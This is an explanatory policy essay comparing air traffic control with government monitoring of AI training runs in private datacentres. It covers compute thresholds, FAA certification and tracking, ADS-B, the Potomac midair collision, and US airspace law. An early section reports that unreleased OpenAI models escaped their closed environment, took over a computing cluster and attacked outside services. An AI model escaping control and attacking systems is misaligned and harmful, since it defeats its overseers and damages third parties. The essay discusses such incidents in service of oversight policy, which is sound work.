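# Air traffic control as a model for monitoring AI training in private datacentres

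## What does it mean to monitor AI training the way air traffic is monitored?

Air traffic control tracks aircraft and instructs pilots so that the aircraft stay apart. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs it, and its controllers know the identity, position and altitude of almost every airliner over the country. Governments have no comparable view of artificial intelligence (AI) training. The most capable AI models are trained for weeks or months in private datacentres, and officials mostly learn about them from the companies that train them, often after training has finished.

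Some researchers want governments to know about AI training runs while they are happening, and air traffic control is a natural model for this. The usual objection is that the two cases are fundamentally different, because aircraft cross shared airspace while AI companies train their models in private datacentres.

### Training runs and compute

A model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, and a training run is the computation that sets them. In the first and usually longest stage, the software uses the current numbers to guess the next word in a piece of text, compares the guess with the real word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make the right guess more likely. It does this over trillions of words. Later stages train the model in other ways, such as having it solve problems whose answers a computer can check. Running the finished model to answer requests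 is a separate activity called inference, though the same chips can do both.

Compute means computing power. Engineers count it in chips or in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and they give the size of a training run in total FLOP. Suppose one AI chip (a processor built for this kind of arithmetic) sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take that chip about 8,000 years, or a hundred thousand such chips working together about a month. Ten thousand chips could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in the same time.

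Policymakers care about these totals because they can learn something about a model from its compute before anyone has tested it. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (2024), an early and widely used study, attributes much of the past decade's progress to an exponential rise in the compute used for training. GovAI's summary of the study, which has the same title, describes scaling laws: as compute goes up, a model's score on its training task (guessing the next word, say) improves by a predictable amount. These scores aren't enough to predict what the model will be able to do, but regulators can still write an amount of compute into a rule.

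Chips in these quantities need a datacentre, a building full of computers with its own power supply and cooling. Most large AI datacentres are private. The developer may own the building or rent the computers from a cloud provider. Few firms can afford either at the largest scale. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) put the cost of a frontier system, one of the most capable of its day, at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and counted five to ten American firms that build them. There are therefore few companies to keep track of, even if monitoring their training runs is difficult for other reasons.

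### Why watch a run before it has finished?

One reason is that policymakers lack information. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) observed that they knew only what companies had chosen to tell them about generative AI models, and it proposed a simple register of who was training the most advanced ones. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says in its policy framework *Policy on the AI Exponential* that California and New York now require developers to publish a safety framework and report on the capabilities and risks of their frontier models. But these reports are still the companies' own accounts, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) holds that self-reporting does not replace outside checks.

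A second reason is that a model can do harm before its release. IFP, an American think tank, recounts that in July 2026 several copies of unreleased OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment in which the company was running them, took over one of its computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. August (2026), who audits AI systems, adds in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that teams inside OpenAI had seen warning signs for weeks before anyone outside the company heard of the incident. August concludes that what outsiders learn about an AI system's failures generally depends on the goodwill of its builders.

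This is good evidence that a check at the moment of release can come too late, but weaker evidence for tracking training runs, because an official who knew only that OpenAI had a large run under way would not have known about the escape. August instead proposes model registration before deployment, incident reporting by a legal deadline, and audits that cover the testing environment.

The strongest reason to monitor AI training, judging by the 2026 literature, is that a promise to slow down means little if nobody can check it. Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, describes how far the company has handed its own research to its models and considers how this could lead to an AI system that designs and trains its successor without people. The report favours having some way to slow this down. But as quoted in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation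 of AI* (2026), it says a pause would require several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It also warns that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that a company that secretly continued could take the lead.

A month later, staff of the leading AI companies made a related request to the US government. Their statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asks for help in building tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary, but does not specify the tools. Fortune (2026) reported that it had more than 1,200 signatures. IFP finds the word "pacing" vague and thinks slowing progress should not be decided lightly. It still recommends that government and industry build a trial datacentre whose activity outsiders can fully verify, and that intelligence agencies develop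 ways to monitor AI compute without other countries' cooperation.

### The FAA's two jobs

The phrase "an FAA for AI" can refer to either of two quite different jobs the FAA does. *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found that the agency's powers cover both the systems on board aircraft and air traffic control.

The first job is certification. Before an airliner of a new type carries passengers, its maker must get the FAA's approval by showing that the design meets safety standards. In assessing the product, the agency relies heavily on documents and tests that the maker supplies. It also certifies airlines and pilots.

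The second job is tracking. Scientific American's *Can AI Replace Air Traffic Controllers?* describes how controllers follow each flight using radar and the position data that aircraft send out automatically. FAA head Bryan Bedford credits the safety of US airspace to controllers who keep planes apart at every stage of the journey, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). Tracking follows an activity and has to continue for as long as the activity does.

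Certifying aircraft and controlling air traffic are both necessary, because a controller cannot learn where an aircraft is tonight from the manufacturer's certificate, or judge the quality of its wing from a radar screen. Controllers track aircraft and also give pilots instructions. The comparison with AI training mainly borrows the tracking, which would provide a current picture of who is doing what, and where. Whether anyone should also have the power to order a training run to stop is a separate question, and one could support monitoring without supporting that power.

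Most proposals for an FAA for AI copy its certification of aircraft. In the best-known recent one, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argues that requiring companies to be open about their safety practices is no longer enough. He says frontier models now resemble cars, airplanes or drugs, which are essential to a modern economy but can kill many people if designed or operated badly. Under his proposal, which is modeled on the FAA, a qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research where it speeds up the other three. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release or deter the company from going ahead. Developers would also have to secure their models against theft and report safety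 incidents promptly.

All of this follows the way the FAA treats a new aircraft type, and none of it lets officials see training in progress. OpenAI's blueprint of the same month is similar but weaker. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the blueprint's centrepiece is a mandatory pre-release evaluation by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation overran its deadline.

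Certification depends on something like tracking in one respect, which is determining which models the rules cover. Anthropic's proposed rules would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, provided that the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development. The developer knows how many FLOP went into a model, but a regulator must either accept the developer's count or have an independent way to check it. If the company never announces a model, the regulator may have no count to accept.

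People disagree about how far to trust the developer. In September 2026, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* than he had in June, calling for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. He asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The call for a slower pace also shifts attention from the first job to the second. A limit on pace seems hard to enforce by looking only at the models companies choose to release, because pace depends on what the companies are doing.

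A smaller group of proposals does come close to tracking:

- Asterisk's *How We Can Regulate AI* suggests that anyone with a large number of chips should have to register a training run before starting it. This would do for a run roughly what a flight plan does for a flight.
- Lawfare uses the term "visibility" for knowing who develops and uses compute-intensive AI, and how. One route would be to make cloud providers monitor large-scale use of their machines, which raises privacy concerns.
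- Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, would place outside auditors within AI companies to check how they divide their compute. In one version a company would have to spend perhaps 70% on inference for outside users and 25% on safety research that it publishes. They describe their ideas as tentative, the product of about a week's work.
- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out a treaty that would cap the FLOP in a training run. Inspectors would enforce the cap by tracking AI chips and verifying what their owners use them for. Its drafters accept that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

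*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) perhaps best states the common aim, which is to assure governments that nobody is carrying out unsafe or secret frontier training runs without their knowledge and oversight.

### Has anyone made the comparison with air traffic control?

Published work has hardly developed the idea of monitoring AI training the way air traffic is monitored. *Towards International Governance of AI?* (Crowcroft and Nakib) lists the tracking and control of air traffic among the technologies that the world already governs in common, alongside nuclear weapons, radio spectrum and the weather. It does not develop the example or apply it to training runs, and it goes on to argue that AI is unlike everything on the list. *The Control Tower Fallacy* (Cox, 2026), a software company's marketing paper, uses an airport control tower as an image for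 businesses that watch their own AI agents, and does not deal with governments or training. Most other writing on AI and air traffic control is about using AI to help the controllers.

Proposals for monitoring compute have generally drawn on analogies other than air traffic control. *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* compares compute with uranium in an appendix. Anthropic's report draws on missile treaties. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* would find hidden training runs the way investigators work under anti-money-laundering (AML) rules, by assembling scattered records into one picture.

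So the objection from private property has no canonical author, and what follows is a reconstruction of it.

### The argument in steps

1. The government can monitor flights because aircraft travel through a shared public space.
2. Training runs take place on private property, on machines that belong to private companies.
3. Therefore the government's ability to monitor flights does not carry over to training runs.

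The conclusion does not follow from these premises alone. The first premise describes one source of visibility, and according to the second, training runs lack it. But they might be visible for some other reason. People who make this argument rarely state the further premise it needs, which is that nothing else could give the government a similar view of a private datacentre.

The conclusion also combines two claims. The legal claim is that the government is not allowed to monitor training, because owners have rights over their buildings, machines and records that no airline has over the sky. The practical claim is that the government could not detect training even if it tried, because walls and ordinary-looking computers hide it, whereas radar can detect aircraft in the open air. Either claim could be true without the other. Inspectors with a legal right to enter might be unable to tell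 training from inference, or a court might forbid officials to use an instrument that could detect a training run from across the street.

The word "public" in the first premise is ambiguous in the same way. It may mean that nobody can exclude the government from the sky, or just that things in the sky are easy to detect. Other places can have one of these properties without the other. The high seas belong to no one, yet navies have great trouble finding submarines in them, while anyone passing on the road can see what is growing in a farmer's private field.

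Each part of the argument therefore has to face both a legal and a practical test.

| Part of the argument | Legal test | Practical test |
|---|---|---|
| Flights are visible because the sky is a shared public space | Is the sky public property, and is that why the government may monitor it? | How does air traffic control know where aircraft are? |
| Training runs take place on private property | Can US officials enter a private datacentre or search its records? | What can outsiders learn about a datacentre, and why does a training run stay hidden inside it? |
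| Nothing else could supply a similar view (unstated) | Can the law make companies report their training runs, as it does for other private facilities? | Could chips report a run, and would the methods used at other private facilities work for AI? |

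## How does air traffic control know where aircraft are?

Controllers know where airliners are mainly because airliners carry equipment that reports their position. Radar can detect an aircraft that reports nothing, but it shows only the aircraft's position, not its identity or altitude. Controllers get the rest of their information from flight plans, radio calls and two devices that federal rules require airliners to carry, the transponder and ADS-B.

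### One flight, from plan to runway

American Airlines flight 5342 left Wichita, Kansas, for Washington on the evening of 29 January 2025. It collided with an Army helicopter just short of the runway. Until its last minutes, however, it was an ordinary flight. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, told Congress that the departure, cruise and initial descent had been uneventful. (Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, which investigates US air accidents.)

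Before any such flight, the airline files a flight plan with the FAA. The plan gives the flight number, aircraft type, departure time, route, cruising speed and altitude, and destination. Airliners fly under instrument flight rules, so the crew also needs a controller's clearance before setting off. By then the controller knows what the crew intends to do. The clearance includes a four-digit code, which the crew enters into the transponder. Each digit runs from 0 to 7, so there are 8^4 = 4,096 possible codes. The FAA's computers record which flight has which code.

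Once the aircraft is in the air, primary radar can pick it up. The radar sends out a pulse of radio waves and times the echo from the aircraft's body. Radio waves travel 300,000 km in a second, so if the echo returns after half a thousandth of a second, the pulse has travelled 150 km there and back, and the aircraft is 75 km away. The direction of the antenna gives the bearing. Primary radar doesn't need the crew's cooperation, but the echo does not identify the aircraft, a typical air traffic radar cannot measure its height, and rain and flocks of birds produce echoes too.

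A second radar antenna sends out a coded signal, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a four-digit code and the aircraft's altitude. Newer transponders, known as Mode S, also send an address unique to the aircraft. Software matches the four-digit code to the flight plan and puts the flight number and altitude next to the blip on the controller's screen. The altitude comes from the aircraft's own instruments. The federal rules in eCFR's *Equipment, Instrument, and Certificate Requirements* require the transponder to report it in steps of 100 feet and to match the altimeter to within 125 feet 95% of the time.

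Flight 5342 was also broadcasting ADS-B. According to the NTSB's final accident report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), an aircraft with this equipment works out its position by GPS and transmits it at least once a second, along with its altitude and speed. Radar updates each position only every 5 to 12 seconds because its antenna has to turn. Mountains also block radar, whereas ADS-B ground stations are small enough to go where a radar tower would not fit.

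Controllers learn by radio what a crew will do next. About five minutes before the collision, flight 5342's first officer called the tower at Reagan National Airport, expecting to land on runway 1. The controller asked whether the crew could take runway 33 instead. They discussed it and accepted, so the controller knew the aircraft would turn off its path and circle to runway 33. Crews repeat instructions back so the controller can hear whether they have understood. Tower controllers also look out of the window and normally see the flight land.

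### What controllers do not learn

By the end of a flight, controllers know which aircraft it was and where it went, second by second. They do not know:

- what cargo was in the hold;
- who the passengers were;
- why anyone on board was travelling;
- what papers or data they had with them.

There are small exceptions. A medical flight usually identifies itself as one because it gets priority, and in an emergency the controller will ask how many people are on board. Other agencies do check what aircraft carry. The Transportation Security Administration, for example, checks passengers' names and screens their bags, but on the ground and under separate rules.

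A controller's task is to keep aircraft apart, and knowing their positions is enough for that. An official monitoring AI training who knew that 50,000 chips were running in a certain building would still need to know whether they were training a model or answering customers' requests, which is more like knowing an aircraft's cargo than its position.

### Why pilots want controllers to see them

A collision can destroy both aircraft, so each crew has a strong reason to want everyone else to know where it is. Controllers using radar generally keep airliners at least 5 nautical miles (9.3 km) apart en route and 3 nautical miles (5.6 km) apart near airports, unless there is enough height between them, usually 1,000 feet. Two airliners flying straight at each other, each at 450 knots, would close a gap of 5 nautical miles in only 20 seconds.

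Pilots cannot rely on their eyes to spot other aircraft at high speeds, and at night they may struggle even at low speeds. The NTSB found that the crew of flight 5342 did not notice the helicopter until about a second before impact.

Airliners therefore carry a backup that works without controllers, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). It sends signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out how far away they are and whether they are getting closer. If a collision looks likely, it warns the crew and may tell them to climb or descend. When both aircraft have the full system, the two systems coordinate so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. The FAA made TCAS compulsory on large airliners in 1989, three years after a collision near Cerritos, California, killed 82 people.

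TCAS gives no protection against an aircraft whose transponder is off, so if a pilot switches off a transponder to avoid attention, the equipment that would keep other aircraft away can no longer detect the plane. ADS-B also offers pilots a more everyday benefit. The FAA's *Frequently Asked Questions* point out that those who fit a receiver, known as ADS-B In, get free traffic information and weather reports.

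A pilot benefits directly from being visible, but AI developers have no equivalent reason to want to be monitored. Training runs in different datacentres cannot collide, and a company is no safer because a rival knows what its chips are doing. The nearest equivalent is the joint pause that Anthropic's June 2026 report considers, in which a company might accept monitoring in exchange for having its rivals monitored too.

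### The ADS-B rule and public flight tracking

Regulation, rather than pilots' self-interest, put ADS-B on every airliner. The FAA published its requirement in May 2010 and applied it from January 2020, which gave owners almost ten years to buy the equipment. The airspace where aircraft must broadcast, listed in 14 CFR 91.225, includes all airspace from 18,000 to 60,000 feet, the airspace around and above busy airports, and most airspace above 10,000 feet over the 48 contiguous states. Aircraft with the equipment must generally keep it transmitting at all times, even outside those areas.

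A companion regulation, 14 CFR 91.227, sets the standard for the broadcast, which includes the aircraft's position and velocity in three dimensions, its identity, and several measures of how far a receiver can trust the data. One measure gives the accuracy of the position, and another gives the probability that an onboard malfunction is producing misleading information. These measures deal with faulty equipment and would do little against someone who deliberately sent false data.

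The broadcasts are unencrypted because a pilot needs to receive the position of any aircraft nearby, whoever owns it and whatever country it comes from. Encrypting them would mean giving the key to every operator in the world, and a key held by so many people would not stay secret for long.

As a result, anyone can listen with a receiver that costs less than a hundred dollars. Thousands of hobbyists have put one on a roof or windowsill and connected it to the internet. Websites such as Flightradar24 and FlightAware combine these feeds into live maps that show much of what controllers see.

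The sites can also locate some aircraft that do not broadcast their positions. If several receivers pick up the same transponder signal, the differences in arrival time show where it came from. A radio signal travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so if it reaches one receiver ten millionths of a second before another, the aircraft is 3 km closer to the first. The Army helicopter was not transmitting ADS-B on the night of the collision, but the NTSB found part of its track, calculated this way, in public databases.

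An open signal is also easy to fake, which is a reason to check it against another source. ACAS Xa, the newest collision avoidance system for airliners, uses ADS-B but checks it against transponder replies, and can fall back on the replies if the two disagree. No airline uses the system yet. A company's report on its own training runs would need a similar independent check, because the company may have more reason to mislead than a pilot does.

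### Where the picture has gaps

Controllers know much less about aircraft outside the airspace where the equipment rules apply. In uncontrolled airspace, most of which is close to the ground and away from busy airports, a pilot flying by eye in good weather needs no flight plan, radio or transponder. The same is true in much of the controlled airspace below 10,000 feet. Balloons, gliders and old aircraft built without an electrical system are exempt from ADS-B in many of the places where other aircraft must have it. An owner without the equipment can also ask controllers for permission to make a particular flight, with at least an hour's notice.

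Most drone operators, by contrast, may not broadcast ADS-B without special permission, because large numbers of drones could crowd the frequency.

The most contested gap involves government aircraft. Under 14 CFR 91.225, the FAA may let an aircraft stop broadcasting during a sensitive defence, homeland security, intelligence or law enforcement mission if broadcasting would compromise the mission or put people at risk. In a May 2024 agreement, the FAA and the Defense Department went further, stating that the Secretary of Transportation could not require ADS-B equipment on special mission aircraft.

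Controllers can lose track of an aircraft when someone deliberately conceals it. On 11 September 2001, hijackers switched off the transponders on three airliners, and controllers lost one of them, American 77, for about half an hour as it flew towards Washington. It was a large aircraft in clear air, within range of working radar, but it was difficult to find among the other echoes without a transponder signal to identify it.

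These gaps suggest that what controllers know depends mostly on the equipment that the rules require each aircraft to carry, whatever the legal status of the air, rather than on the openness of the sky. For example, a controller may have an airliner on the screen but not a glider crossing the same county that afternoon. The open sky still helps in one important way, because primary radar can give controllers some information about an aircraft that is trying to hide.

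### The collision near Reagan National Airport

The helicopter that hit flight 5342 was an Army Black Hawk on a training flight, following a published helicopter route down the Potomac River. About two minutes before the collision, when the aircraft were 6.5 nautical miles apart, the controller told the helicopter's crew about the airliner. They said they had it in sight and asked to use visual separation, in which a pilot takes responsibility for staying clear of another aircraft by watching it. The controller agreed. The crew had probably not identified the right aircraft, since several were approaching in the dark and poor radio reception had kept them from hearing the word "circling" in the controller's message.

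A conflict alert sounded in the tower about 20 seconds before impact. The controller asked again whether the helicopter's crew could see the airliner and told them to pass behind it, but one of the helicopter's pilots pressed the transmit switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked that instruction. The two aircraft collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 67 people on board.

Much of the debate that followed was about the helicopter's failure to broadcast ADS-B. Its transponder could broadcast ADS-B and the setting was on, but other settings, entered wrongly at installation, had disabled the function. The FAA had no ADS-B data from the helicopter for the previous two years. *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (McKenny, 2026) reported that seven other Black Hawks in the same battalion had not been transmitting either, and that the Army was unaware of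 it. Even if the function had worked, the crew would have been under orders not to use it, because Army procedures treated training on mission routes as sensitive.

The NTSB nevertheless concluded that the missing broadcast made no difference to what the controller or the airline crew knew. The helicopter's transponder was replying to radar, so the controller already had its position and altitude. The airliner had no ADS-B In, so it could not have received the broadcast. Its TCAS detected the helicopter and gave a traffic warning, but below about 900 feet on descent the system does not issue instructions to climb or descend.

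A working receiver on board the helicopter might have helped more. The helicopter's pilots had tablets that could have warned them of the airliner 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots rarely looked at their tablets when flying low on these routes, and their helmets could not play the tablets' audible alerts.

The collision happened even though the controller had the information. One person was handling both helicopters and airliners that night. Homendy testified that 12 aircraft were on the controller's frequency about 90 seconds before impact, and that there were 29 transmissions in the last two minutes.

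The FAA as a whole had even more warning. Its data showed that aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other an average of about 390 times a month from October 2021 to December 2024. The NTSB put the FAA's decision to run a helicopter route so close to a runway approach, and its failure to act on the evidence of risk, among the causes of the accident. Similarly, officials with a live picture of AI training would need the time and expertise to interpret it, and someone with the authority to act on what they found.

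The NTSB had recommended ADS-B In for years. In November 2024, two months before the accident, the FAA replied that it would not pursue further ADS-B requirements. It changed its position after the accident. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. Negotiators then spent months on the differences between the two bills, especially over military aircraft (Walsh, 2026, *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements*).

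They announced an agreement on 7 December 2026, and both chambers still had to vote on it. The agreement would require aircraft that must broadcast ADS-B to receive it as well by the end of 2031, and would stop the military from using the exemption for routine flights, proficiency flights or carrying other federal officials. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), a statement from its Democratic members, says the military had "exploited" the exemption, and lists audits and yearly compliance reviews meant to prevent this. The helicopter's flight, an annual check of a pilot's skills, would probably no longer qualify. But a narrower exemption would not have made that helicopter broadcast, because its transponder had the wrong settings and nobody had noticed.

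### Owners who do not want the public to follow them

An ADS-B broadcast normally identifies the aircraft, and the FAA's registry has long allowed the public to look up its owner. Together they let anyone follow a private jet and work out who might be on board. The best-known person to do this is Jack Sweeney, who as a student posted the movements of Elon Musk's jet.

The FAA offers aircraft owners two privacy programmes. Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed removes an aircraft from the flight data that the FAA supplies to tracking companies, but it has no effect on sites that get their data from hobbyists' receivers. The Privacy ICAO Address programme, which the FAA describes on its *Equip ADS-B* page, gives an operator's aircraft a temporary address that the public registry does not link to the owner. The aircraft still appears on the map, and someone who sees it leave a known hangar may be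 able to guess whose it is.

Congress added stronger protection in section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024. On request, the FAA must withhold a private aircraft's registration number from broad distribution for noncommercial flights. It must also withhold the owner's personal details from public view in the registry. In March 2025, the FAA began taking requests to hide names and addresses from its websites (FAA, 2025). AIN's *FAA Allows Owners To Shield Registration Details* (2025) reported that business aviation groups had lobbied for this on security grounds.

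Sweeney, in *Thoughts on FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 and Data Privacy*, argues that none of this will stop the tracking. The law limits "broad dissemination", which Sweeney contends does not include answering a freedom of information request. Trackers can also identify an aircraft from its pattern of flights. Sweeney has an obvious interest in the matter, but the technical part of the argument is persuasive, because a law about the FAA's websites does not change the radio signal.

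Owners want the FAA to do more to protect their privacy. In a letter, *Implementation of Section 803 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024* (AOPA, 2026), four associations of pilots and operators object that the law forces owners to give their names and addresses to register an aircraft, and that outsiders then use the information for purposes unrelated to safety. One such purpose is billing. The House's ALERT Act included a clause against using ADS-B data to identify aircraft for billing without the owner's consent, and a consumer group attacked the clause, according to *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (Ryan, 2026).

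The owners' letter does not object to air traffic control's own access to the data, and section 803 preserves that access by exempting data that government agencies exchange, including for managing traffic. The dispute is about who else may see the data and how they may use it. AI companies could likewise accept reporting to a regulator but oppose a public map of their training runs. They could keep their data private more easily than aircraft owners can, because a confidential report does not have to be broadcast over an open radio channel.

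## Is the sky public property, and is that why the government may monitor it?

The sky over the United States is public in the sense that anyone who follows the rules may fly through it. But the Supreme Court has traced federal aviation law to Congress's power over commerce, not to government ownership of the sky. That power also covers businesses on private land. The openness of the sky matters mainly because a pilot flying in plain view has a weak claim to privacy.

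### From the landowner's sky to a public right of flight

Under an old common law rule, whoever owned land also owned the space above it, to any height. Coke, Blackstone and Kent, whose books trained generations of English and American lawyers, all repeated it. The rule caused few problems when neighbours were arguing about overhanging roofs. But a plane crossing the country passes over thousands of properties, and under this rule each owner could have sued for trespass.

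The U.S. *Air Commerce Act of 1926* gave the public a right to fly through "navigable airspace", which it defined as the air above the minimum safe altitudes of flight that the Secretary of Commerce was to set. The Secretary also had to register aircraft, rate their airworthiness and write traffic rules, including rules for identifying aircraft and preventing collisions. Anyone who broke the traffic rules faced a civil penalty of $500.

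The Act also declared that the United States had complete sovereignty over its airspace "to the exclusion of all foreign nations". This was a claim against other governments rather than a claim to own the air. Under the same section, foreign military aircraft needed permission from the Secretary of State, and foreign civil aircraft could fly there only if their own government gave American aircraft a similar privilege.

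Opening the sky to the public did not give the government a way to track aircraft. Federal air traffic control began only in 1936. The first controllers had no radar, so they moved markers across a map as crews reported their positions. In June 1956, two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. The public had had a right to fly there for thirty years, but the airspace was uncontrolled, so no controller was keeping the two aircraft apart. In 1958, Congress passed the *Federal Aviation Act*, which created the Federal Aviation Agency, now the Federal Aviation Administration.

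### The statute today

The main provision is now section 40103 of title 49, which the U.S. Code (2023) lists as *Sovereignty and use of airspace*. It has three elements:

- The US government has exclusive sovereignty over US airspace.
- Every citizen has a public right of transit through the navigable airspace.
- The FAA must plan and assign the use of that airspace, and must write traffic rules for purposes that include identifying aircraft and preventing collisions.

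Only the FAA's duty to manage the airspace gives officials a reason to track anyone. Sovereignty determines which country's law applies, and the right of transit belongs to the people flying. The duty to manage requires the FAA, in areas it sets aside for national defence, to restrict or prohibit civil aircraft that it cannot "identify, locate, and control".

The right of transit also means that the FAA has to justify its restrictions by the purposes Congress gave it, such as safety, efficiency and national security. It therefore has less discretion than a landlord, who can refuse a tenant or set almost any terms.

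### The chicken farm under the flight path

Thomas and Tinie Causby bought 2.8 acres near Greensboro, North Carolina, in 1934 and raised chickens there. Smithsonian magazine's *How Much of the Sky Overhead Do You Own?* quotes Thomas Causby's testimony that the nearby airport was then "just a little old landing field". In May 1942, the US military began using the airport for bombers, transports and fighters.

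The approach to one runway crossed the farm 83 feet above the ground, 67 feet above the house and 18 feet above the tallest tree. The airport used this runway for only about 4% of take-offs and 7% of landings, but some aircraft flew low enough to blow old leaves off the trees, and their landing lights lit up the farm at night. Frightened chickens flew into the walls and died, as many as ten in a day and about 150 in total. The Causbys slept badly and gave up their chicken business.

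They could not sue the military for trespass, because the government is generally immune from lawsuits unless it consents. Their lawyer, William Comer, argued instead that the flights had taken their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the government, agreed and put the loss at $2,000.

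The government took the case, *United States v. Causby* (1946), to the U.S. Supreme Court. It argued that Congress had opened the navigable airspace to everyone, and that the aircraft had kept to an approved path and never touched the Causbys' land. It also argued that landowners do not own air they have not built in or otherwise occupied.

The Court ruled for the Causbys by five votes to two, but it accepted part of the government's case. Justice William O. Douglas wrote that the old rule that landowners owned the air up to the heavens "has no place in the modern world". He called the air a "public highway", as Congress had declared. He reasoned that letting landowners enforce claims to all of it would obstruct air traffic and give them something that belonged to the public.

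The highway did not extend down to the approach path at 83 feet, however, because Congress had defined navigable airspace as the airspace above the minimum safe altitude. That altitude was 500 feet by day and 1,000 feet at night for airlines, and between 300 and 1,000 feet for other aircraft. The government had approved the path as safe for landing, but this did not make 83 feet the minimum altitude for flight.

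Douglas also argued, independently of the statute's wording, that people cannot use land without some of the air above it, because without it they could not put up a building, plant a tree or even run a fence. The Court held that landowners own at least as much of this air as they can occupy or use in connection with the land. It did not matter that the Causbys had built nothing 83 feet up. If the government had built an elevated railway over the farm at that height, it would have taken part of their property even if every support stood on someone else's land.

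Flights over private land are therefore a taking only when they are so low and so frequent that they directly interfere with the owner's use of it. The Court did not say how high the owner's airspace goes. It sent the case back because the lower court had not described exactly what the government had taken. In *Causby v. United States* (1948), the Court of Claims defined what was taken as a right to fly over the farm between 83 feet, the height of the approach path, and 365 feet, which was 300 feet above the tallest object on the land. The Causbys received $1,060 for the land and $375 for the chickens, according to Smithsonian magazine.

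Justice Hugo Black dissented. He thought that noise and glare might justify an ordinary claim for damages, but that the Constitution left Congress free to settle the rights of landowners and pilots as aviation grew.

Congress later changed the definition, and since 1958 navigable airspace has included the air that aircraft need to take off and land safely. This removed one of the grounds on which the Causbys had won, but it did not end landowners' claims. In *Griggs v. Allegheny County* (1962), airliners taking off from Greater Pittsburgh Airport passed 30 to 300 feet above a house, sometimes only minutes apart, and the family eventually moved out. None of the flights broke the rules, but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the county, which owned the airport, had to pay for the right to use that air.

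So private airspace starts at the ground and has no fixed ceiling. Neither case cast doubt on the government's power to control air traffic above a house or farm. The owners had a right to payment, which is different from a right to be free of regulation. Someone who objects to monitoring because a datacentre is private property needs to say which of these rights they are claiming.

### Does the government own the air?

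*Causby* may have encouraged the idea that the sky is public property. Douglas described the air above a landowner's immediate reach as part of the "public domain", a phrase Americans often use for land that the government owns. Eight years later, the Court gave a more careful account in *Braniff Airways, Inc. v. Nebraska State Board of Equalization and Assessment* (1954).

*Braniff* was a tax case. Nebraska taxed airlines on a share of their aircraft's value, based on how much of their business they did in the state. Mid-Continent Airlines, which later merged with Braniff, made 18 scheduled stops a day in Omaha and Lincoln, and the state billed it $4,280.44 for 1950. The airline argued that federal regulation of air commerce left no room for such a tax.

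The Court disagreed. Justice Stanley Reed wrote that the federal laws were "bottomed on the commerce power of Congress, not on national ownership" of the navigable airspace, and he distinguished ownership from sovereignty. Sovereignty is the authority to make and enforce law in a place, and ownership is a right to use something and keep others out. For example, the United States has sovereignty over a Nebraska farmer's cornfield but doesn't own it.

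Reed's statement was part of the Court's reasoning for rejecting the airline's argument. When Congress regulates under its commerce power, a state keeps any authority that does not conflict with federal law, so Nebraska could still tax the aircraft.

Reed supported the point by citing the House committee's report on the 1926 bill, which compared the air to navigable rivers. Congress controls navigation on a river even though the state or adjacent landowners own the bed and banks.

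Some states went further and declared the air to be private property. Under North Carolina's statute, which the Court quoted in *Causby*, landowners also owned the space above their land, subject to a right of flight. According to *Braniff*, more than twenty states adopted the model law that contained this provision. The provision is hard to reconcile with Douglas's phrase "public domain", but the federal traffic rules did not depend on which description was correct. Pilots had to follow them whether or not the state below had passed such a law.

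### Could Congress regulate datacentres in the same way?

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce with foreign countries and among the states. Large training runs are easy to connect with both. Factories abroad make most of the chips. Developers often rent those chips from cloud providers that serve the whole country, and the developers sell access to the finished model in every state.

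Training a model in one's own building and never selling it may still count as commerce under the Supreme Court's reasoning in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942). Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, was allowed to plant 11.1 acres of wheat under a federal quota but planted 23, and argued that the extra wheat was for use on his own farm. The Court upheld the penalty because many farmers doing the same would together affect the national market. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its software or do its research has a weaker case than Filburn did, since it is using the model to run a national business.

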